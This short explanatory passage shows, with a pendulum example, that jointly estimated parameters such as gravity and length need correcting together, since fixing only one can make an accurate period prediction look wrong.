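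When parameters jointly affect a prediction, their estimates need to be replaced with the true values together, because correcting only one can make an accurate predictor appear to have failed. For example, the video encoder stuck at its training maximum estimates gravity as 12 m/s² and length as 1.4 metres. For a pendulum with true values of 13 m/s² and 1.5 metres, these errors nearly cancel, and the predicted period would be only about 0.6% too long. Correcting gravity alone would make the period about 3.4% too short.
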